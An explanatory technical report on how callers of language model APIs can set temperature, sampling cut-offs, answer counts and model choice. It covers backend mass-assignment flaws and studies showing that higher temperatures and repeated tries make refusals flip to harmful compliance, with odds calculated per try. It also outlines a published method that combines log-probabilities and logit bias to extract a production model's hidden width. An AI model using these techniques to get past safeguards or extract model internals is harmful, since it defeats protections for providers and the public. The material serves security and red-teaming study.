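# Caller-controlled temperature, token limits and model choice in language model APIs: risks and controls

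## What a generation request contains and who controls it

A language model API lets a program send text to a large language model over the internet and receive generated text. The company that runs the model and offers the API is the provider; OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest. Besides the text, every request has fields that name the model, set how random its choice of words will be, and limit the length of the answer and the number of versions the server produces. These fields are the generation settings, and whoever fills them in and sends the request is the caller.

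Developers need these settings. A program that sorts invoices should give the same answer each time, while one that suggests product names should vary its answers. But the caller is not always the developer or the person who pays, and then a setting can do harm. Most obviously, long or numerous answers run up a bill and occupy a server that other people are waiting for. An assistant that its developer tested at one setting can also make mistakes when a caller chooses another. Some settings weaken safeguards, either by making the model decline fewer harmful requests or by sending the request to a model with looser protections.

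### How a model writes, token by token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Providers also bill by the token. To produce an answer, the server feeds the model the conversation so far, and the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token, the text matches a stop string that the caller supplied, or the answer reaches a length limit.

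Each new token requires another run of the model, so the length of the answer strongly affects computing time. Several generation settings act after the model has scored the possible next tokens and before the server draws one. These settings change only how the server uses the scores to pick a token, and they leave the model unchanged.

Suppose the answer so far is "Your parcel will arrive on", and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 50%, "Tuesday" 30%, "Friday" 15% and "the" 5%. The server divides the model's scores for these words by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a low temperature, the server picks "Monday" nearly every time. A high temperature makes the four probabilities more equal, so "the" appears more than 5% of the time.

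Top-k and top-p remove candidates altogether. With top-k at 2, the server keeps the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to 62.5% for "Monday" and 37.5% for "Tuesday". With top-p at 0.9, it keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 90%. "Monday" and "Tuesday" reach only 80%, so the server also keeps "Friday" and drops "the". Top-k always keeps the same number of candidates, while top-p keeps fewer when one token is much more likely than the rest.

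### The fields of a request

A web shop's chat assistant might send the following request. It uses the chat API format described in OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, a format that many other companies have copied.

```json
{
  "model": "small-model",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Where is my parcel?"}
  ],
  "temperature": 0.7,
  "top_p": 1,
  "max_completion_tokens": 500,
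  "n": 1,
  "reasoning_effort": "low"
}
```

The model name is a placeholder because some current models would reject this request. OpenAI warns that supported fields vary by model, and LiteLLM, which makes gateway software for language models, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting when reasoning is on.

The `model` field determines which model answers the request and the price per token. OpenAI released two models on 17 November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs a quarter as much, at $2 and $10.

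OpenAI accepts a `temperature` between 0 and 2 and a `top_p` between 0 and 1, and recommends changing only one of them. A `top_p` of 1, as in the example, removes no candidates. OpenAI's chat API has no top-k field. Anthropic's API had one, but RubyDoc.info's *Class* page for Anthropic's Ruby library marks it as deprecated, and models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not accept it.

`max_completion_tokens` is a hard cap on the tokens the server generates for a request. Anthropic calls the same limit `max_tokens` in *Create a Message*, the equivalent reference page for the Claude models, and notes that a model may stop earlier. Both companies' caps include reasoning tokens, which many recent models generate to work through a problem before they answer. A cap of 500 can therefore leave fewer than 500 tokens for the reply about the parcel.

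The `reasoning_effort` parameter controls how much of this preliminary thinking the model does. OpenAI has seven values for it (`none`, `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`), but not every model supports all of them. For example, the lowest value on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page is `low`. Lower effort generally means a quicker answer and fewer billed tokens, but the model may do worse on a hard question.

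Finally, `n` is the number of separate answers. The server runs the loop that many times on the same question, and the customer pays for the tokens in every answer. In early November 2026, OpenAI gave the permitted range as 1 to 128. By the end of the month, it had added that its newer models reject the field, even when its value is 1.

### Who the caller can be

Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The key is usually the provider's only information about who sent the request, so the provider treats every value in the request as the account owner's choice, even if a stranger chose it.

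In the simplest case, the caller is a paying customer who writes the requests and receives the bill. If they request 128 long answers, they waste their own money, and the provider can leave that decision to them. But the customer can harm others by slowing the servers they share, or by using the settings to get past a safeguard and then using the output to harm someone. The provider's main sanction for the second kind of harm is to close the account. Anthropic has a dedicated error code for organizations it has disabled for trust and safety reasons.

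An application's end users reach the provider indirectly. The shop's customer types into a web page, which sends the text to the shop's own server (the backend), and the backend sends a request to the provider with the shop's key. The shop is the application operator, which builds the product and pays for its use. If end users can change the generation settings, the shop pays for whatever they choose. Other shoppers may suffer too, because the provider's rate limits apply to the shop as a whole. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows an account on its first paid tier 500,000 tokens a minute, and one visitor with very long answers can use up a large part of that. The shop may also have to answer for what its visitors generate. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let operators attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that the provider can trace abuse to one person.

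Anthropic has also begun to let operators charge requests to their customers. An operator does this with a field named `billing_policy`, and Anthropic rejects the request unless the customer has linked an Anthropic organization and agreed to pay. By default, the sender pays. Because `billing_policy` is part of the request, customers who are allowed to edit the request could switch the charge back to the operator.

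Many companies put a gateway between their staff and the models, a server that forwards requests and can check or change them. The company pays for the requests, and a team that chooses expensive settings leaves less of the budget and rate limits for its colleagues. A gateway can also make it harder to tell which settings apply. The gateway from Vercel, a web hosting company, has a general field for reasoning effort and a separate block of options for each provider. When a request sets the effort in both, the value in the block overrides the general field, so a company that checked only the general field would miss the value that takes effect.

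An organization that hosts a model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead of paying a provider per token. A request that uses a lot of computing time delays the other clients in the queue. The organization must also decide alone which fields to accept, and its server may support more fields than OpenAI's API does. Poolside's *Create chat completion* describes an OpenAI-compatible API with additional fields such as `min_p`, which sets another cut-off for unlikely tokens, and `chat_template_kwargs`, which changes how the server assembles the messages into the text that the model reads.

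Someone with a stolen key can set every field in a request, and the key's owner gets the bill. The owner may also lose the account if the thief breaks the provider's rules. Spending limits cap the charges. Anthropic rejects requests once an organization passes its tier's monthly spending threshold, and it also restricts how quickly usage can grow. The same limits apply to the owner's product, so a thief who exhausts them also takes the product offline.

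### A backend that copies every field

Of these callers, the end user of an application is the one who most often gets control by accident. The following JavaScript backend code is enough to give them that control.

```js
app.post("/chat", async (req, res) => {
  const answer = await openai.chat.completions.create({
    model: "small-model",
    max_completion_tokens: 500,
    ...req.body
  });
  res.json(answer);
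});
```

The developer has chosen a cheap model and a modest output cap. The spread syntax (`...`) then copies every field of the browser's JSON into the provider request, replacing any of the developer's values that have the same name. The shop's own page sends only the message, so everything works in testing. But a visitor can use an ordinary browser's developer tools to send the backend any JSON, including a different `model` and a different cap. The backend then sends that request to the provider under the shop's key, so the visitor can change these settings even though the key never leaves the server.

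If the shop's model is priced like GPT-6.2 Sol, a 500-token answer costs half a cent. TrustList, a directory of software services, gives a maximum answer length of 128,000 tokens in its *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry, the same maximum that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra. At Astra's price, an answer of that length would cost $5.12, roughly a thousand times as much. This is an upper bound, because the model may stop before it reaches the limit.

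Moving the three dots to the top of the list would make the developer's model and cap override the caller's, but any field the developer did not set would still get through. With `service_tier`, a caller can request OpenAI's fast mode, which doubles the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI uses `safety_identifier` to tell end users apart, so a visitor could change it with each request to appear as a new person. The sound fix is for the backend to build the provider request itself and take from the browser only the fields it means to accept.

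Web developers have long called this kind of mistake mass assignment. In the textbook case, a site copies a submitted profile form straight into the database record, so a user can add a field that makes them an administrator. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, listed mass assignment separately in its 2019 list of the ten main API risks. In the 2023 edition, it merged the entry with excessive data exposure because it traced both to a failure to check which properties of an object a user may read or change, according to release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. The merged category, broken object property level authorization, is third on the list (Rapid7, 2023).

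Under OWASP's definition, reproduced in *Broken Object Property Level Authorization*, an endpoint is vulnerable if a user can change, add or delete a sensitive property that they should not be able to access. The shop's backend meets that definition. It also fits the description in *API 03:2023*, an entry on APIsecurity.io, of an incoming payload "blindly transformed into an object". The one difference is that the textbook site stores the object, whereas the shop sends it to a provider that acts on it immediately and charges for it. The other half of the merged category also applies, because the last line of the code returns the provider's entire response to the browser, including any extra data the visitor has switched on, such as token probabilities.

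OWASP's definition does not determine which properties are sensitive. An administrator flag clearly is, but a temperature field looks harmless, and a developer who has read the OWASP list carefully might still accept one from the caller.

### MITRE's entry on inference parameters

The closest thing to an official description of the risk in such fields is *CWE-1434*, "Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters". MITRE, an American non-profit, added it in September 2025 with version 4.18 of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), its catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. The entry applies when a product relies on a generative model whose settings, such as temperature, top-p or top-k, lead to an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs. It is imprecise in places, as it also mentions learning rates and training failures, which these settings do not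 affect.

In MITRE's example, a developer has set a coding assistant's temperature to 1.5, where the default is 1 and the permitted range is 0 to 2. The higher value makes the assistant more likely to recommend a software package that does not exist. An attacker who can guess the invented name registers a malicious package under it, and a programmer who runs the suggested code installs the attacker's software. The corrected version sets the temperature to 0.2. MITRE adds that nobody can work out the best value in advance, that too low a value may make the assistant less able to handle unusual problems, and that some risk of invented packages remains at any temperature. It therefore also advises checking independently that each package exists and comes from a trusted source.

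It is hard to say how often this goes wrong in practice. MITRE notes that, as of version 4.18, there were no clear examples in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities in particular products. It suspects under-reporting, because people who file reports may describe the result, such as the execution of malicious code, without learning that a setting contributed to it. That is plausible, but for now the case for CWE-1434 rests on reasoning and laboratory measurements rather than on recorded attacks.

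MITRE also assumes throughout the entry that the developer picks the values. It traces the weakness to training, deployment and maintenance, and its general remedies are testing, monitoring and documentation. None of these restricts who may set the values, which is a separate problem from whether the values are well chosen. A developer could follow MITRE's advice, choose a temperature of 0.2 after careful tests, and put the assistant behind a backend like the shop's. Any user could then send 1.5, and the tests at 0.2 would be of little use in predicting the output.

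## Temperature and repeated sampling: effects on refusals and errors

How much a change of temperature alters an answer depends on how far the most likely token is ahead of the others. If the model gives token *i* a logit of $z_i$, the server picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the server uses the logits exactly as the model produced them. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so servers treat it as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, a method known as greedy decoding.

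Suppose the first token of a model's answer to a harmful request is realistically either "Sorry", which begins a refusal, or "Sure", which begins the help the caller wants. If the logit of "Sorry" is higher by 4, the probability of "Sure" at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{4/T})$.

| Temperature | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% |

The model and its logits are the same in every row, yet the unwanted opening is more than six times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 1. A larger lead gives more protection. If "Sorry" led by 10 logits, the chance of "Sure" would rise from 0.005% at a temperature of 1 to 0.7% at 2, which is a much larger relative increase, but "Sure" would still be rare. When "Sure" is ahead, a higher temperature produces more refusals.

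In practice, an answer that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal a sentence later. But the opening matters a lot. In their review of earlier work in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note that the effects of safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer.

Top-p can remove the unlikely opening altogether. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 98.2%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that token and the server can never pick "Sure". At a temperature of 2, "Sorry" falls to 88.1%, which is below 90%, so the server keeps both tokens and picks "Sure" 11.9% of the time. In this example, top-p stops excluding "Sure" at a temperature of about 1.8. An operator who fixes top-p but lets callers choose the temperature may therefore find that top-p no longer removes any tokens. This assumes that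 the server applies the temperature before top-p. In the reverse order, "Sure" would be excluded at any temperature. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, so a value of 1 removes "Sure" at every temperature and any higher value keeps it.

### Many tries at the same request

An unlikely answer becomes likely if the caller asks often enough. If each answer has a probability *p* of being unsafe, and the draws are independent, the chance that *k* answers are all safe is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is therefore

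$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1.8%, as in the example at a temperature of 1, 50 tries give a chance of about 60%. At a temperature of 2, seven tries give almost the same chance.

A caller can get many of those tries at once with the `n` field (very large values have crashed servers, as a later section describes). Where an API accepts a seed, the number from which the server generates its random draws, each new seed gives a new draw. The caller can also send the request again. OpenAI's newer models reject the `n` field, which makes the tries less convenient but does not reduce how many a caller can make. The tries are cheap because refusals are short. Fifty refusals of 100 tokens each would cost five cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's output price, if the provider charges for them at all.

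Retrying a request often changes the answer even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), where the server always picks the highest-scoring token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five seeds, for 20 answers per request and model. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can change which token ranks first when two have nearly equal scores.

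Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), at least one of the 20 answers complied fully with the harmful request. Among these, the median expected number of tries before the first such answer was two, and five were enough for 69%. If a model complies with a request only once in a hundred tries, there is an 82% chance that none of its 20 answers will comply, and the combination would not count as exploitable. The median therefore describes the easier cases, and the true number of exploitable combinations is probably higher than 454.

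### Why an average over prompts misleads

The formula for repeated tries applies to one prompt at a time, so an average over many prompts cannot replace *p*. Suppose a test finds 1% of all answers unsafe. If every prompt has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, 50 tries per prompt will produce at least one for about 40% of the prompts. If instead one prompt in a hundred always gets an unsafe answer and the rest never do, the average is the same, but 50 tries will produce unsafe answers for only 1% of the prompts. An attacker would still prefer a model of the second kind, because the bad prompt, once found, works on the first try.

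Real models lie between these extremes. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected five answers to each of 60 harmful requests from a range of reasoning models. For Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, 72.7% of the answers were safe. If every request had the same chance of getting a safe answer, all five answers would have been safe for about 20% of the requests. In fact, all five were safe for 41.7%. Some requests almost always got a safe answer, so others got unsafe answers more often than the average suggests.

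Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences between prompts to predict failures that a test is too small to show. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. If a model receives *n* queries with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

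$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of complying with each of 1,000 queries, there is a 63% chance that it complies with at least one, even though a tester who tried any one of them would almost certainly see a refusal. But most of the risk often comes from the few queries the model is most likely to comply with, and a test with 1,000 queries will probably not contain the worst query in 100,000.

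To estimate that query's probability, Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1% and the worst in 1,000 has 5%. Their scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.43. Extending the line and converting the scores back to probabilities gives about 14% for the worst query in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

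They tried the method on several Claude models from 2024, using generated queries that requested instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment with real repeated sampling, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

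These forecasts are accurate enough to be useful for events nobody has yet seen. But the method assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, and attackers change their wording when something works. It also assumes fixed generation settings. Jones and colleagues define the overall risk for one answer per query at a temperature of 1, and a caller who raises the temperature changes every probability in the forecast.

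### What experiments on temperature found

Researchers have measured the effect of temperature on refusals since at least 2023, and their results seem to conflict. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models, including members of the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, by changing only how the server generated the answers. They proposed safety training on answers generated under many different settings, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), who built the SORRY-Bench collection of harmful requests, found no significant effect when they switched to greedy decoding.

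The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues tried many settings on each request and kept the most harmful answer, so their 95% reflects the effects of both repeated tries and the settings. Xie and colleagues compared the overall rate across settings.

Latif and colleagues studied that second question using a version of OLMo 3 7B, a recent model, that had been through the first stage of instruction training. They held top-p at 0.9, varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6, and collected one answer per request. The requests came from two collections of hazardous prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was unsafe. SORRY-Bench also has its own judge, which measures whether an answer fulfills the request.

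| Temperature | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The unsafe rate changes little at temperatures up to 1, and the differences between those rows are no larger than chance variation. When Latif and colleagues ran the same model twice with greedy decoding, the unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 3.9% and 3.0%.

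At temperature 1.3 the unsafe rate more than doubles on both collections, but SORRY-Bench's own judge (last column) found that the model fulfilled fewer requests at 1.3 than at 1, and none at 1.6, where the text had degenerated. Some of the answers that Haiku marked as unsafe at high temperatures may have been half-garbled text that touched on the harmful subject but was of no use to anyone. The sweep therefore shows that a caller can ruin the output, but gives no clear evidence that a caller gets more usable harmful help at 1.3. OpenAI allows temperatures up to 2, well past the point where this model stopped producing sensible text.

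The top-p of 0.9 might partly explain the flat part of the table, since it removes unlikely openings as described above, but it is probably not the whole explanation. When Latif and colleagues replaced top-p with a top-k of 50 at a temperature of 1, which would leave a second-ranked opening in place, the unsafe rates were 4.1% and 6.4%, close to the 3.4% and 6.0% with top-p. For most of these requests, refusal was presumably so likely that neither cut-off mattered.

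#### Stable averages and unstable answers

An average can stay level while individual answers change considerably. Larsen counted how often the decision on a request changed between seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance, and a request counted as "flipped" if its five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
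|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The mean share of requests that flipped rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Yet the rate of full compliance across the models was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that this may reflect less coherent answers rather than better safety. The formula gives another reason why flips can increase without more compliance overall. A higher temperature produces some unsafe answers to requests the model usually refuses, but also some refusals of requests it usually answers, and the two partly cancel out.

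A flip is often less serious than a change from refusal to full help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the share of requests whose label changed anywhere in the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable requests had switched only between partial help and refusal. A closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. These requests were concentrated where the rules are unclear. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

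Some flips come from the judge. Nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers still received mixed labels. Larsen had left the judge at its API's default temperature of 1, so its answers were also random draws. Llama had one such case in 643. The increase with temperature is too large and too consistent to come from the judge alone, but the flip rates at a temperature of 0 are partly noise.

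SafeChain's result fits the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues varied the temperature for two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and measured the share of requests for which all five answers were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.

This measure is stricter than an average, and it depends on how much the answers vary as well as on how many are unsafe. At a temperature of 0, the five answers to a request are nearly identical, so they tend to be all safe or all unsafe. At a higher temperature they differ, and one unsafe answer is enough to fail the request. The share of requests with five safe answers can therefore fall even if the total number of unsafe answers stays the same. The fall from 30% does mean that someone with five tries is more likely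 to get at least one unsafe answer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety itself gets worse as temperature rises, which may be true, but the fall alone does not establish it.

#### Where temperature seems to matter more

The clearest sign that temperature can weaken a safeguard comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Their method, PreSafe, trains a reasoning model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse a request. At a temperature of 0.6, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way complied with 5.4% of the plain harmful requests in the StrongReject collection and 18.8% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. When Chen and colleagues varied the settings for this model and a similar one, attacks succeeded more often at higher temperatures, and the success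 rate on disguised requests rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Raising top-p or top-k also increased the success rate, but by less.

The judge is again a weakness. For this sweep the researchers used GPT-4o mini, whose verdicts differed by around 10% from those of their main judge. In an earlier comparison, only 77% of the answers that GPT-4o mini flagged were counted as successes by the majority of four candidate judges. Flagging too many answers would raise the whole curve, but would not obviously produce a bend at 0.8 unless the judge flagged disordered text more readily. Latif and colleagues' results suggest this possibility is worth checking.

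If the rise is real, the type of request may explain why OLMo 3 showed nothing comparable below a temperature of 1. The baseline alone doesn't explain the difference, because both models refused most requests. Latif's and Larsen's requests were plain, and a model may favor refusing a plain harmful request by many logits. Jailbreak prompts are written to reduce that margin, and when the margin is small, a moderate rise in temperature adds more unsafe answers.

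Reasoning may also play a part. The OLMo 3 model Latif tested answered directly, while SafeChain and PreSafe tested models that write out long chains of thought. Each token in those chains is drawn at random, giving the reasoning another chance to turn toward compliance. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning weakened refusals. Switching it off cut the success rate of disguised requests against the original 7-billion-parameter model from 79.6% to 24.8%. But none of these researchers ran the same model with and without reasoning across a range of temperatures, which would settle the question.

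All of these sweeps used small open models of no more than 12 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the large commercial models, several of which no longer accept a temperature setting. For small models and plain requests, the evidence suggests that a temperature up to 1 has little effect on the average rate of unsafe answers and a larger effect on whether the model makes the same decision when a request is repeated. For disguised requests, a higher temperature will probably increase the rate of unsafe answers somewhat.

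### Invented packages and endless loops

A wrong answer can do harm even when no refusal is involved. Solid research supports MITRE's example of a coding assistant that recommends nonexistent software packages. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented more package names at higher temperatures.

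An attacker who plans to register a malicious package under an invented name cares less about how many names a model invents than about how often it repeats the same one. Spracklen and colleagues took a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten times. The invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A high temperature probably adds more names that don't recur, since it makes the server pick unlikely tokens that it is unlikely to pick again. Those names still break a programmer's code, but an attacker can hardly guess them in advance. The recurring names are more dangerous, and a low temperature does not remove them, because the model assigns them the highest probability. This is a good reason to follow MITRE's advice and check every recommended package independently.

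Low temperatures can also make a model repeat itself. Once a text has repeated a phrase, another repetition is often the most likely continuation, so a server that nearly always picks the most likely token may never leave the loop. In its developer guide for Gemini 3, a model family released in November 2025, Google strongly recommended keeping the temperature at its default of 1. It warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. The corrected value in MITRE's example, 0.2, is well within the range Google advised against.

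An operator cannot make an application safe just by choosing the lowest temperature. Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical because they gave the most consistent refusals, which is sensible advice for the models in that study. On a model like Gemini 3, a low temperature could produce an answer that repeats itself until it reaches the output cap, with the operator paying for every token. A caller who can set the temperature can cause this as easily as the problems of a high temperature.

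### What a test at one setting leaves unmeasured

A typical safety test sends each harmful prompt once, at one temperature, and reports the share of unsafe answers. The result can be unreliable even for that one setting. Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding to compare a reasoning model with a version that had received further safety training. In one run the retrained version was 3.0 percentage points less safe than the original, and in a second run with the same recorded settings it was 5.5 points safer. For their main comparison they switched to eight answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

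More answers help only up to a point. If $p_i$ is the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt *i* and the test collects *K* answers for each prompt, the variance of a prompt's measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

The second term comes from the random draws and shrinks as *K* grows. The first comes from differences between prompts, so sampling more answers to each prompt doesn't reduce it. A test with 200 prompts and a thousand answers to each would measure the model's behavior on those prompts very precisely, but might still miss the kind of prompt on which the model fails.

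The number of answers needed per prompt depends on the temperature. Larsen compared the label of a single Llama 3.1 8B answer with the majority label of five answers at the same temperature. The labels matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Agreement above 97% required one answer at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and all five at 0.7 and 1.

But agreement with the majority is the wrong standard if the caller can retry. A prompt that gets four refusals and one harmful answer counts as refused. If the model really does answer it harmfully one time in five, ten tries have an 89% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A more informative test would measure the share of prompts that get at least one harmful answer in *k* tries, with *k* set to the number of tries a caller can make.

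The test also can't establish how the model will behave at settings it did not cover. OLMo 3's results at temperatures up to 1 did not indicate what happened at 1.3. If callers can choose any temperature up to 2, the operator needs results up to 2, combined with the top-p and top-k values callers can set. It is usually easier to fix these values in the backend and test the application with them, so that the tested temperature is the one in use. Fixing the values does not prevent retries, because a caller can send the same request 50 times using only permitted values.

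## Token probabilities and logit bias: how they exposed model internals

Some APIs let callers request log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer, often with the same figures for a few alternatives. This is a faster way to find out how likely a model is to start its answer with "Sorry" than sending the request many times. Another request field, the logit bias, raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens before the server draws one. Developers have good uses for both, but in 2024 two research groups used them together to work out part of the internal structure of commercial models.

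### What developers use the fields for

A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, and lower values mean less likely tokens. In the parcel example, "Monday" had a probability of 50%, or a log-probability of −0.69, and "the" had a probability of 5%, or a log-probability of −3.00.

These figures are most useful in classification. Suppose a shop has a model label each email as a complaint or a question. Log-probabilities show how certain the model was of each label, so the shop's program can accept a label at 99% and pass one at 55% to an employee. The shop should first compare the probabilities with the correct labels for a sample of emails, because labels given a probability of 90% may be right less than 90% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities to match the actual accuracy is called calibration.

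OpenAI accepts a logit bias from −100 to 100 for each token the caller lists. A bias of *b* multiplies the token's odds relative to any other token by $e^b$, which is about 2.7 for a bias of 1. A bias of −100 effectively bans the token, and 100 makes it practically the only choice. The shop could use this to keep a word out of its replies or to limit its classifier's answers to the two labels.

### Why the two reveal more together

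APIs return log-probabilities for only a few tokens at each position. In 2024, the researchers could see five per position, while GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

A logit bias can bring any other token into view. Suppose an API returns only the top two tokens, and the caller adds a bias of 5 to "the" in the parcel example. The probability of "the" rises from 5% to 88.7%, and "Monday", now in second place, falls from 50% to 6.0%. Their log-probabilities differ by 2.70. Subtracting the bias of 5 gives −2.30, so without the bias "the" is one tenth as likely as "Monday". The caller has learned this about a token that was originally fourth on the list. In general,

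$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where token *i* received the bias *B* and token *R* did not, *z* stands for the original logits, and *y* for the log-probabilities that the API returned. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the model's complete list of scores for a prompt, apart from a constant added to all of them, which has no effect on the probabilities.

An API that returns log-probabilities but doesn't accept a logit bias only ever reveals scores for the top few tokens. If it accepts a bias but doesn't return log-probabilities, a caller can still work out the scores by testing how large a bias each token needs before the server picks it, but this takes many more requests than using both fields. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) obtained four scores per request with both fields, while their best method without log-probabilities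 needed 3.7 requests per score. They estimated that working without log-probabilities costs ten times as much overall.

### How the scores reveal a model's width

A language model computes its scores in one last, simple step. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector *x*. The model then multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, which has one row of *h* numbers for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

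$$z = Wx$$

The number *h* is the model's width, or hidden dimension. It is usually a few thousand, much smaller than *V*, and companies often keep it secret because outsiders could use it to estimate the size of the whole model.

The following toy model has five tokens and a width of two.

| Token | Row of *W* | Scores for prompt 1, *x* = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, *x* = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, *x* = (5, 5) |
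|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 5 |

For token D and prompt 2, for example, the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. An outsider sees only the scores, but in every row the score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 plus the score for prompt 2. Some such relation must hold, because any hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). For the same reason, the column of scores for any further prompt will be a combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, known as the rank, therefore never exceeds two, so the outsider can infer that the width is two.

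The same argument works for any size. If the hidden vectors of many prompts form the columns of a matrix *X*, the collected scores are *WX*, and their rank cannot exceed *h*. It reaches *h* if the prompts are varied enough and no column of *W* is redundant. The outsider can remove the unknown constant in each prompt's scores by subtracting token A's score from all the others. This is the same as subtracting A's row from every row of *W*, and the result still has only *h* columns, so the same limit on rank applies.

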